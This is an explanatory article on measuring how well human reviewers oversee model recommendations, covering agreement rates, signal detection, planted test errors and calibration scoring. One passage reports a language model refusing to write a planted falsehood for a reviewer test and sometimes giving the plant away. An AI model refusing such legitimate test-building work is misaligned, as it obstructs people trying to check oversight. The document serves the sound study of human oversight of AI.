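# Measuring the quality of human judgment in review tasks

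## Review tasks and the two unknowns in scoring a reviewer

In a review task, a person called the reviewer accepts, rejects or changes a proposed decision. Here the proposal comes from a model, meaning any computer system that takes in the facts of a case and produces a recommendation, from a simple points formula to a large neural network. Organisations employ reviewers because the law requires a human decision, or because models make mistakes that someone should catch. It is hard to establish whether a given reviewer does catch them, even with a complete record of the reviewer's decisions.

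Courts provide a well-studied example. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can go free on a signature. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial that randomised whether the judge saw that recommendation.

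Radiologists do review work when detection software marks suspicious spots on a scan and they decide which marks show disease. This work now happens outside the laboratory. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* covers a breast-screening trial with 105,934 women.

Claims work can formally include review even when staff do little checking. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many staff passed the notices on without a proper check, under targets that rewarded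 volume.

A newer kind of reviewer approves the work of an AI agent, which carries out a task by itself over many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Notation

Four quantities describe a single case in a review task. The letters for the recommendation and the two decisions follow Ben-Michael and colleagues.

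- **A**, the recommendation: the decision the model proposes.
- **D(0)**, the unaided decision: what the reviewer would decide without seeing the recommendation.
- **D(1)**, the final decision: what the reviewer decides after seeing it.
- **T**, the ground truth: the correct answer, where one exists and somebody can learn it.

On an insurance claim, A might be "reject", D(0) "accept", D(1) "reject" and T "accept". The model was wrong, and its recommendation led the reviewer to reject a claim they would have correctly accepted alone. An override is a case in which D(1) differs from A, and the agreement rate is the share of cases in which the two are equal.

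Three properties of a reviewer are worth measuring. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the decision matches T. It usually refers to final decisions, but one can also ask how accurate the unaided decisions would have been. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a well-calibrated reviewer marks 200 decisions "90% sure", about 180 should be correct. Independence is harder to define. It is roughly the degree to which the reviewer's decisions come from their own examination of the case and would have been the same without the model. The obvious first step in measuring it is to compare D(1) with D(0).

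Measuring a reviewer's accuracy or calibration requires knowing T, the correct answer. Measuring independence requires knowing D(0), the decision the reviewer would have made without seeing the recommendation. Nobody observes D(0) in ordinary work, because the reviewer sees the recommendation before deciding.

### Two reviewers with the same record

Suppose a model recommends accepting or rejecting each of 1,000 claims, and is wrong on 100 of them. Two reviewers, X and Y, each see the recommendations and review all 1,000 claims, and they make identical final decisions. Each overrides the model 50 times, correcting 40 wrong recommendations and changing 10 that were right. Each accepts the other 950 recommendations, of which 890 are right and 60 are wrong. Each reviewer therefore gets 890 + 40 = 930 claims right, compared with 900 for the model alone.

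The files don't record what X and Y would have decided without the model. In this example, X would have made the same 1,000 decisions. Y would have disagreed with the model on 250 claims, but switched to the model's recommendation after seeing it on 200 of them, which left the 50 overrides.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that are right | 930 | 930 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that are right | 40 | 40 |
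| Claims on which D(0) differs from A | 50 | 250 |
| Claims on which the model moved the reviewer to its side | 0 | 200 |

If someone learns T, records can supply the first three rows but not the last two. Because X and Y agree on every claim, no statistic computed from A, D(1) and T will separate them, however many claims it includes.

One might reply that the difference doesn't matter if the results are the same. On this batch, Y did get more claims right with the model than Y would have alone. Only 60 wrong recommendations got through in total, so the model was wrong on at most 60 of the 200 claims on which Y gave way. If it was wrong on *k* of those 200, Y alone would have got 730 + 2*k* claims right, which is between 730 and 850.

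But Y's gain from deferring depended on this model. Without the model, X still gets 930 right, while Y loses at least 80 correct answers. If an update makes the model worse, Y's past willingness to give way is a reason to worry that Y will accept many of the new errors, and the old score of 930 doesn't show that risk. The organisation would also be wrong to count Y's 950 agreements as 950 confirmations by a second judge, because Y started from the opposite view on 200 of those claims.

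Y is a realistic character. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced readers. The system was simulated and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so these figures do not transfer directly to a clinic, but the drop among very experienced readers makes it hard to believe that experts are immune to wrong suggestions.

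### What is missing without T, and without D(0)

The first unknown is the ground truth, T. Another reviewer might see the same 1,000 claims and also override the model 50 times, but be correct in only 10 of those overrides. This reviewer fixes 10 wrong recommendations but replaces 40 right ones with wrong answers, ending with 870 right answers, fewer than the model would have had with no reviewer. The agreement rate is 95%, the same as for X and Y. Without T, we can't tell from the number of overrides whether a reviewer improved the model's results or made them worse.

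The 97% approval rate in Claude Code has this defect. Most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful user would approve most of them too. To test a case with a known answer, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it had replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published this result while arguing for replacing permission requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The result is far more informative than the 97% because the experimenters knew T for that command.

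In many review tasks, T becomes known late, only for some cases, or never. A judge who imposes cash bail on a defendant will not find out what the defendant would have done if released on a signature. Sometimes T may not exist at all. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a court ruling has no standard of correctness outside legal procedure, so the outcome of one procedure can be checked only by another procedure.

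A missing D(0) is a different problem, and knowing T perfectly does not solve it. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but calls the officers' autonomous judgment into question. That doubt is justified, but the agreement rate alone can't resolve it. X and Y also agree with their model 95% of the time, though one never changed a decision to match the model and the other did so on 200 claims.

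The Dane County trial shows how much an estimate of unaided agreement can change the interpretation of a reviewer's agreement rate. When the judge saw the recommendation, the decision matched it in 716 of 948 hearings, or 75.5%. When the judge did not see it, the decision still matched in 659 of 943 hearings, or 69.9%. Because the hearings were randomly assigned to the two groups, the difference of about 5.6 percentage points (with a standard error of 2.0) estimates the effect of showing the recommendation. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so the 75.5% figure alone could overstate how much the judge relied on the formula. This fits the broader literature on criminal justice, in which *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) finds at most modest effects of AI aids on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

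Even so, 5.6 points is a net figure. If the recommendation pulled the judge toward it in some hearings and pushed the judge away in others, the two effects partly cancel, and the trial cannot show which hearings were affected in which way, because each has only a D(0) or a D(1) on record. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) came closer to recording both by having nine radiologists read the same twenty brain scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Repeating every review is practical for twenty scans but much harder for an office with 1,000 claims to settle, and a second reading may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the software.

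### Who needs the measurement

These questions will soon become pressing under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on such output automatically or too much.

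These duties do not apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act this year because standards, guidance and national authorities were running late, according to recital 40 of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which cover areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

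Laux and Ruschemeier read "effectively" as a legal standard that a company has not met if it never checks whether its measures against automation bias work. They then ask how anyone would prove in court that the bias had occurred, which raises both unknowns. A single decision will rarely prove it, because it does not show what the overseer would otherwise have done. Calling a decision biased also requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. For now, they see expert testimony about working conditions as the only viable way to prove bias, supported by evidence such as time stamps that show a review was rushed.

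Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which is already in force, raises a related problem. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. As Laux and Ruschemeier describe the EU Court of Justice's ruling in SCHUFA, a credit-scoring case, what counts is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the responsible person had the power to decide otherwise. That test could matter for the 200 people whose claims Y was talked into deciding the model's way, and nothing in their files would distinguish them from the people whose claims X handled.

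The EDPS paper takes a practical approach. Much of it lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not affect human judgment and that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it. It ends by calling for standardised metrics of how well human oversight performs, because oversight may become a formality without them.

Researchers want the same thing. In the summer of 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science seminar centre in Germany. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, calls evaluation "crucial" because designers can only reach effective oversight by trying a design and correcting it. It also mentions plans for a software toolkit to make oversight testable. The proposed measures include how well overseers detect and override erroneous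 outputs, and how the AI system performs with and without oversight. These measures are sensible, but they all require T. Applied to the 1,000 claims, they give 40 of 100 errors caught, and 930 right answers with oversight against 900 without, for both X and Y.

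## Detecting errors: skill, threshold and test cases with known answers

X and Y could have caught more than 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations just by objecting more often, without learning anything about claims. A reviewer who overrides every recommendation catches all 100 wrong ones but also overrides the 900 right ones. A catch rate therefore means little without the share of right recommendations the reviewer also objected to. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, combines the two rates to measure both the reviewer's skill and their readiness to object.

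### Separating skill from threshold

Here the signal to detect is a wrong recommendation. A hit is an override of a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm is an override of a right one. X and Y have a hit rate H of 40/100, or 0.40, and a false alarm rate F of 10/900, or 0.011.

The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression, on a single scale, of how suspicious the recommendation looks. For right recommendations, these impressions form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong ones, they form a second bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value, d′ ("d prime"). Detection skill is the distance d′ between the centres of the curves. At d′ = 0, right and wrong recommendations look alike to the reviewer, and as d′ grows the curves overlap less. The reviewer objects whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, and can move this threshold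 without getting better at seeing errors.

To recover both from H and F, let z(p) be the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) = 1.96. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the usual formulas to people who check AI-written work:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

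For X and Y, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.011) is −2.29, so d′ is about 2.03 and c about 1.27. The criterion c locates the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two curves. When c is 0, a reviewer misses wrong recommendations at the same rate as they object to right ones. When c is positive, they require stronger evidence before objecting. An impression at X's cut-off is e to the power d′ × c, or about 13, times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones.

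If a reviewer catches every error, z(H) is infinite, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors before dividing. Five catches out of five then count as 5.5/6, or 0.92, and with so few errors the correction changes the score considerably. The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width, which a single pair of rates can't test. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) makes the same assumption in its model of people working with automated classifiers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability, so the same person will have a lower d′ when reviewing a model whose mistakes are subtler.

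An experiment with AI reviewers gives a good reason to report two numbers instead of accuracy alone. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. In the faulty versions, the restaurant broke one of the user's requirements, and the model was always shown a customer review that exposed the fault. The experimenters varied how much detail the recommending assistant appeared to give about its own checking. The models caught 99.3% of the errors with no account of the checking and 100% with the most detailed one, but the most susceptible model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% of the correct recommendations. An accuracy score would have shown that model getting worse, but not that it was still catching the errors and had become more inclined to reject. With so few misses, d′ is hard to estimate, so the raw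 rates are better evidence here. It isn't safe to assume that people would react in the same way, since two of the five models barely reacted.

### Where the threshold should be

Suppose two more reviewers, W and Z, have exactly X's skill, with d′ at 2.03, but object more readily. On the same 1,000 claims, the theory predicts these results, rounded to whole claims:

| Reviewer | Criterion c | Wrong recommendations caught (of 100) | Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | Overrides | Right final decisions |
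|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.27 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 930 |
| W | 0.50 | 70 | 58 | 128 | 912 |
| Z | 0.00 | 85 | 139 | 224 | 846 |

Z overrides the model more than four times as often as X and catches more than twice as many errors, but ends up with fewer than the 900 right answers the model would have got alone. A manager would promote Z if they looked only at catch rates and send Z for retraining if they looked only at accuracy, although training in how to spot errors does not explain the difference between Z and X.

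Whether Z is wrong to object so readily depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If we count costs relative to getting the case right, the best rule is to object when the evidence ratio (the figure of 13 for X) exceeds

β* = (share of recommendations that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The corresponding criterion is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β* is 900/100 = 9, which gives a criterion of 1.08 and about 931 right decisions, just above X's 930. But a missed error might be ten times as bad as a needless override, perhaps because a wrongly rejected claimant loses their home while the override only costs the insurer money. Then β* falls to 0.9, and the best criterion is very close to Z's. If a needless override counts as one unit of harm, Z's mistakes total 15 × 10 + 139 = 289 units, and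 X's total 60 × 10 + 10 = 610.

The frequency of errors matters just as much. If the model improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, β* rises to 99 with misses and false alarms weighted equally, and the best criterion rises to 2.26. A reviewer of X's skill who followed it would catch about 11% of the errors. Any lower threshold would add more false alarms than catches, even though such a low catch rate looks like negligence on a scorecard. Data on the reviewers can't establish how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so an organisation that wants a higher catch rate on rare errors has to decide roughly how much worse it is and tell its reviewers.

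### Planting cases with known answers

To compute any of this, someone must know which recommendations were wrong. Planted cases supply that knowledge by construction, because whoever inserts the error knows the right answer. (Analysts can sometimes estimate skill and threshold from field data instead, with stronger assumptions.)

Airport security uses test cases with known answers on a large scale. A threat image projection system merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener stops the bag or lets it pass, and gets feedback on the inserted image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require the system, and that at many airports screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to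 work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the inserted images.

As the example of Z shows, a screener can reach a minimum hit rate by stopping more bags. Airports could correct for this fairly easily by counting false alarms, because real threats are so rare that practically every stopped bag without an inserted image is one. But if a claims office's model is wrong 10% of the time, an override on an ordinary claim may well be right, so the office would have to plant correct recommendations too, preferably some that look odd at first sight. Peh and colleagues include true but surprising statements alongside the errors in their tests, because a test that scores only hits rewards reviewers for being suspicious.

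They also ran into a practical problem that anyone planting errors in AI output may meet. When they instructed a language model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused, and sometimes its explanation gave the plant away. They now let the model write an honest draft and have a program insert the error afterwards. A further difficulty emerged from their trial runs. Given a faulty draft together with its source, the AI assistant corrected every planted error in 15 runs out of 15. If reviewers may consult an assistant during the test, their score can end up measuring the assistant. (The researchers work for the institute that is developing the test commercially, but this finding hardly flatters the product.)

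Breast screening uses test sets that are separate from ordinary work. Every reader of screening mammograms in the UK must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS. It issues 60 cases twice a year, with more difficult cancers among them than a reader would meet in ordinary work (Yan Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). Unlike in the airport system, readers know when they are being tested, but they all read the same fixed set of cases.

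Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their real detection and recall rates and found only a loose relation. Readers with high sensitivity in real work, meaning that they caught a large share of the cancers, scored higher on the test than readers who were weak on both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). The researchers sorted readers into four groups by real-life performance, and their test statistic implies that the grouping accounts for only about 4% of the variation in test scores. Noise in the real-life rates must explain some of the looseness, but a test score is still weak evidence for judging one reader.

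Differences in threshold can also be mistaken for differences in skill in such comparisons. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers. Those whose real detection rates later improved most had tended to show high sensitivity (a correlation of 0.69) and low specificity (−0.53) on the test. A reader who calls more images suspicious will show this combination, whatever their skill.

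### Rare errors and inflated scores

Tests that contain many errors may overstate how well reviewers detect errors in practice, because people behave differently when errors are rare. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

The best summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between visual search tasks with targets in 40–60% of trials and tasks with targets in 1–30%. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their d′ barely changed, with a difference of 0.13 and an interval that includes zero. Smaller studies reported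 larger shifts, which suggests some publication bias, so 1.80 is probably too high, but it would have to shrink a great deal before the effect disappeared.

Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal stream of mammograms, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer. Readers missed a much larger share of the cancers in daily work than in the session. Miss rates in the clinic ran as high as 30%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Because both settings used the same images, the difference can't be explained by the clinic's cancers being harder to see. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of rarity, because calling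 back an imaginary patient in a test session has no consequences, and that alone might make readers more willing to do it.

Signal detection theory predicts this pattern. A reviewer with X's skill who weighs both kinds of mistake equally and always picks the best threshold would catch 85% of errors when half the recommendations are wrong, 47% when a tenth are, and 11% when one in a hundred is. Real reviewers won't follow the formula exactly. Still, a trainer who tests this person on a set where half the recommendations are wrong may correctly measure an 85% catch rate on that set, but will badly overestimate the catch rate in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

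The same shift is less certain to occur in a claims office. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reviewers seldom do. They also describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback, and the shift reversed. As a category became rarer, people broadened it to include more items. Reviewing claims resembles that task at least as much as it resembles searching X-rays for guns. Planting errors at close to their natural rate is safest, because it avoids having to guess the direction of the shift.

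Planting test cases also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. Detection of the ordinary rare targets improved, rising from 68.0% to 75.6% in one eye-tracking experiment. But when students searched for both T and O and the planted trials contained only one of them, detection of the other letter didn't improve. Students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in the planted trials, which may explain the lack of improvement.

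A claims office that plants only arithmetic errors might therefore get reviewers who are good at catching only arithmetic errors. Their scores on planted cases would keep rising while they missed as many misread medical records as before. This is an extrapolation from experiments with letters on a screen, but varying the planted errors is an easy precaution.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

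Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the airport's inserted images. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic because the item lay at an impossible angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no attacker would hide a weapon. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had projected the threat inside a bag.

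Recognisable fakes could explain only a modest part of the 88% hit rate. For a rough bound, suppose that screeners recognised every unrealistic image as fake and so caught all 34 in every hundred. They must then have caught 54 of the other 66, or 82%. This bound doesn't account for the possibility that a real attacker will use something that isn't in the image library. The researchers expect the hit rate to overstate detection of real threats. They consider it more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on inserted images also do well on a separate certification test.

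Errors in AI output raise the same problem, though less visibly. Planted errors reflect someone's idea of how the model fails, so the test leaves out mistakes that nobody thought of. Peh and colleagues base their planted errors on published studies of machine-written summaries, and use mainly claims that the source doesn't support and omissions of things it does contain. A better source is the model's own confirmed mistakes, if the organisation has kept a record of them and can reuse them with the names changed. Even this record is biased towards errors that someone noticed. The choice of errors also matters when they are used to measure whether the reviewer and the model fail on the same cases.

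Researchers can test whether reviewers recognise planted cases by asking them afterwards to mark the cases they think were planted. If reviewers do better than chance, the catch rate on the planted cases they did not mark is more believable than the rate on all planted cases.

### How many errors a score needs

Catch rates are far less precise than they look. Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works well in small samples, puts the true catch rate between 22% and 61% with 95% confidence, so the reviewer may be missing nearly four in five errors or catching most of them. X caught 40 out of 100, which gives a narrower interval of 31% to 50%.

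We should be just as sceptical of perfect scores. A reviewer must catch 29 errors out of 29 before we can say, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than one in ten, and 59 out of 59 before we can say that they miss fewer than one in twenty. These figures use the same exact method that Peh and colleagues use for their test items.

Comparing two people is harder still. Suppose one reviewer truly catches 40% of errors and another 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the conventional two-sided 5% test, the required number of errors per reviewer is

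n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.2²,

which comes to about 97. The 0.5 is the average of the two catch rates and the 0.2 is the difference between them. Halving the difference, to 40% against 50%, raises the number to nearly 390.

Ordinary work contains only the errors that occur naturally. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, each reviewer must see about 9,700 cases to encounter 97 errors. At 50 cases a day, that takes 194 working days, and someone must then establish the right answer for every case. Breast screening has had this problem for decades. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, and according to *Look how far we have come*, clinical audits can need several years to collect enough data to classify a reader.

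The effect of rarity limits how much planting errors can help, because the total error rate has to stay close to the natural one. Suppose the natural rate is 1% and we want to plant 97 errors without letting the total rate exceed 2%. We then need about 9,500 ordinary cases, almost as many as without planting. Allowing a total rate of 5% cuts this to about 2,300 cases, and 10% cuts it to 970, but each increase makes the conditions less like the real job. At a total rate of 2%, planting saves the work of finding out the correct answers but little of the reviewer's time.

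These calculations also treat errors as interchangeable draws, but we learn much less from 20 copies of the same error than from 20 different ones. Giving every reviewer the same planted cases at least ensures that no reviewer gets an easier set.

### Checking a model that is usually right

The experiments so far mostly use targets that a trained eye can see. Reviewers of AI output often face a fluent argument on a subject they know less well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in that position and told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

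In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

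The published counts allow a rough signal detection analysis. Each participant saw one wrong model answer, 192 in all, and ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases (37.5%). Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must also have ended up with a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases (18%) where the model was right. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, against 2.03 for X. Even 0.6 overstates their skill, because in 20 of the 72 successes the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. With skill that low and a quarter of the answers wrong, the formula for the best threshold gives a criterion of about 1.8. A reviewer who followed it would override about 3% of answers and score barely above the 75% they would get by accepting every answer. These participants could gain almost nothing by adjusting their threshold and needed a better way to tell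 right answers from wrong ones.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Overall, this group did not do significantly better than the other half (73% against 69%). It did do better when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The chance of a bonus for good questioning strategies made no detectable difference.

The second study gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks at $17.50 a question. For each question, they stated their initial view, read a long answer from GPT-4, and then had about 20 minutes to research the matter online. Half of them also got a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer unread would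 have scored 75%. The freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Ten further people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to conclude that the AI answer held good researchers back, but the possibility is worth testing with a larger group. In the researchers' statistical model, questions differed from one another about three times as much as participants did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29), so a reviewer's score on a test set may depend heavily on which questions it includes.

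These were laypeople working on specialist questions, with models that are now several generations old, and an expert reviewer in their own field should manage a higher d′. But more time may not fix the problem, because after 20 minutes of looking for evidence, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before they started, including when the answer was wrong. The researchers think that people took each confirmed detail as support for the conclusion. The same thing happened in the later group, who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer.

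## Calibration: whether a reviewer's confidence matches results

Confidence in wrong answers is a practical problem because organisations use reviewers' confidence to decide which cases get a second look. If reviewers mark their worst mistakes "very sure", those cases don't get one.

A reviewer is calibrated if, at every level of confidence they state, the share of their decisions that are right equals that level. Anyone collecting confidence ratings has to specify whether they refer to the reviewer's unaided decision, their final decision or the model's recommendation, because a person may be well calibrated about one and badly calibrated about another.

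### Calibration, accuracy and resolution

A reviewer can be calibrated without being accurate. Someone who gets 60% of a batch of hard claims right and says "60% sure" each time is perfectly calibrated. X, who got 930 of 1,000 claims right, would be calibrated if they always said "93% sure" and overconfident by six points if they always said "99% sure".

X's constant 93% would not help anyone find the 70 wrong decisions. To help, X's confidence would have to be lower on wrong decisions than on right ones, a property that forecasters call resolution and psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a person who says 100% whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong. Their confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, but if they are often wrong, their calibration is terrible.

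The usual measure of sensitivity is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right decision got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance at distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them completely. This AUC concerns errors in whatever the person is rating, whereas detection skill concerns errors in the model's recommendations. The same paper warns that sensitivity depends heavily on skill at the task, because people use the same evidence to choose an answer and to judge their confidence in it. A low AUC may therefore mean that the cases were hard rather than that the reviewer lacks self-knowledge.

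Poor calibration is easier to correct than confidence that never varies. If a supervisor knows that a reviewer's "90%" usually means 80%, they can read it as 80%. But X always reports 93%, and adjusting that number can't show which of X's judgments are more likely to be right.

People who manage teams of raters also use "calibration" to mean a training session in which everyone grades the same examples and discusses them until they apply the same standard. This makes raters agree more, but even raters in full agreement could all be 95% sure of judgments that are right 70% of the time.

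### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Reviewers who know their confidence will be scored may misstate it to get a better score, so the scoring method has to reward honesty. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each stated probability once the outcome is known. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) defines a rule as proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if every other stated probability has a higher expected penalty.

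The Brier score is strictly proper. For each case it takes the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and it averages these over all cases. Lower is better. Suppose a reviewer believes that a recommendation is right with probability *p* but states *q*. Their expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

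The last term doesn't depend on what the reviewer states, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. A reviewer who believes 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 for stating 0.8, and 0.20 for stating either 0.6 or 1.

Using the plain difference instead of the squared one breaks the rule, though it looks just as reasonable. The same reviewer would then expect a penalty of 0.32 for an honest 0.8 and only 0.20 for claiming certainty, so an office that used this score would teach its reviewers to claim certainty. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalty is infinite when someone is 100% sure and wrong. The Brier score is more practical here because one careless rating under the logarithmic score would ruin a year's record.

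A proper scoring rule encourages reviewers to report their confidence honestly only if they care about their average penalty. If the office gives a bonus to whoever has the best score each month, exaggerating confidence can improve a reviewer's chance of winning it, because exaggeration makes an extreme score more likely.

### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a reviewer states the probability that each of 200 recommendations is right. They give 100 of them a probability of 0.9, and 80 of those are right. They give the other 100 a probability of 0.2, and 20 of those are right. The squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if right, 0 if wrong) add up to 33, so the Brier score is 33/200 = 0.165.

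That single number mixes calibration with resolution. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out the standard way of separating them, which Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- **Calibration error** is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that was right at that rating: ½ × (0.9 − 0.8)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.005. (Forecasters call this term "reliability", confusingly, since a low value is good.)
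- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between the share right at each rating and the overall share, which is 0.5: ½ × (0.8 − 0.5)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09.
- **Uncertainty** is the overall share right times the share wrong: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who said 0.5 on every case would get this score.

The sum is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165, as before. Saying 0.8 instead of 0.9 would have improved the score by only 0.005. A reviewer who said 0.5 throughout would have been perfectly calibrated but scored much worse. The AUC in this example is 0.80. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits this way, including for tasks with more than two possible outcomes.

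The uncertainty term can make scores misleading when reviewers rate their own decisions. X, who says 93% every time, would score 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065. Another reviewer might get only 70% of the same claims right, but report 90% confidence on the half where they are right 90% of the time and 50% on the half where they are right 50% of the time. They would score 0.17, far worse than X, although their confidence is well calibrated and a much better guide to where the mistakes are. An office can avoid this by asking all reviewers for the probability that the same recommendations are right, which makes the uncertainty term equal for everyone.

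### How many ratings a calibration curve needs

A calibration curve plots the share of right decisions against stated confidence, usually after sorting the ratings into groups such as 50–60% and 60–70%. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Many studies summarize the curve with the expected calibration error, the average absolute distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of ratings in each group. In the example of 200 recommendations, this error is 0.05, or five percentage points.

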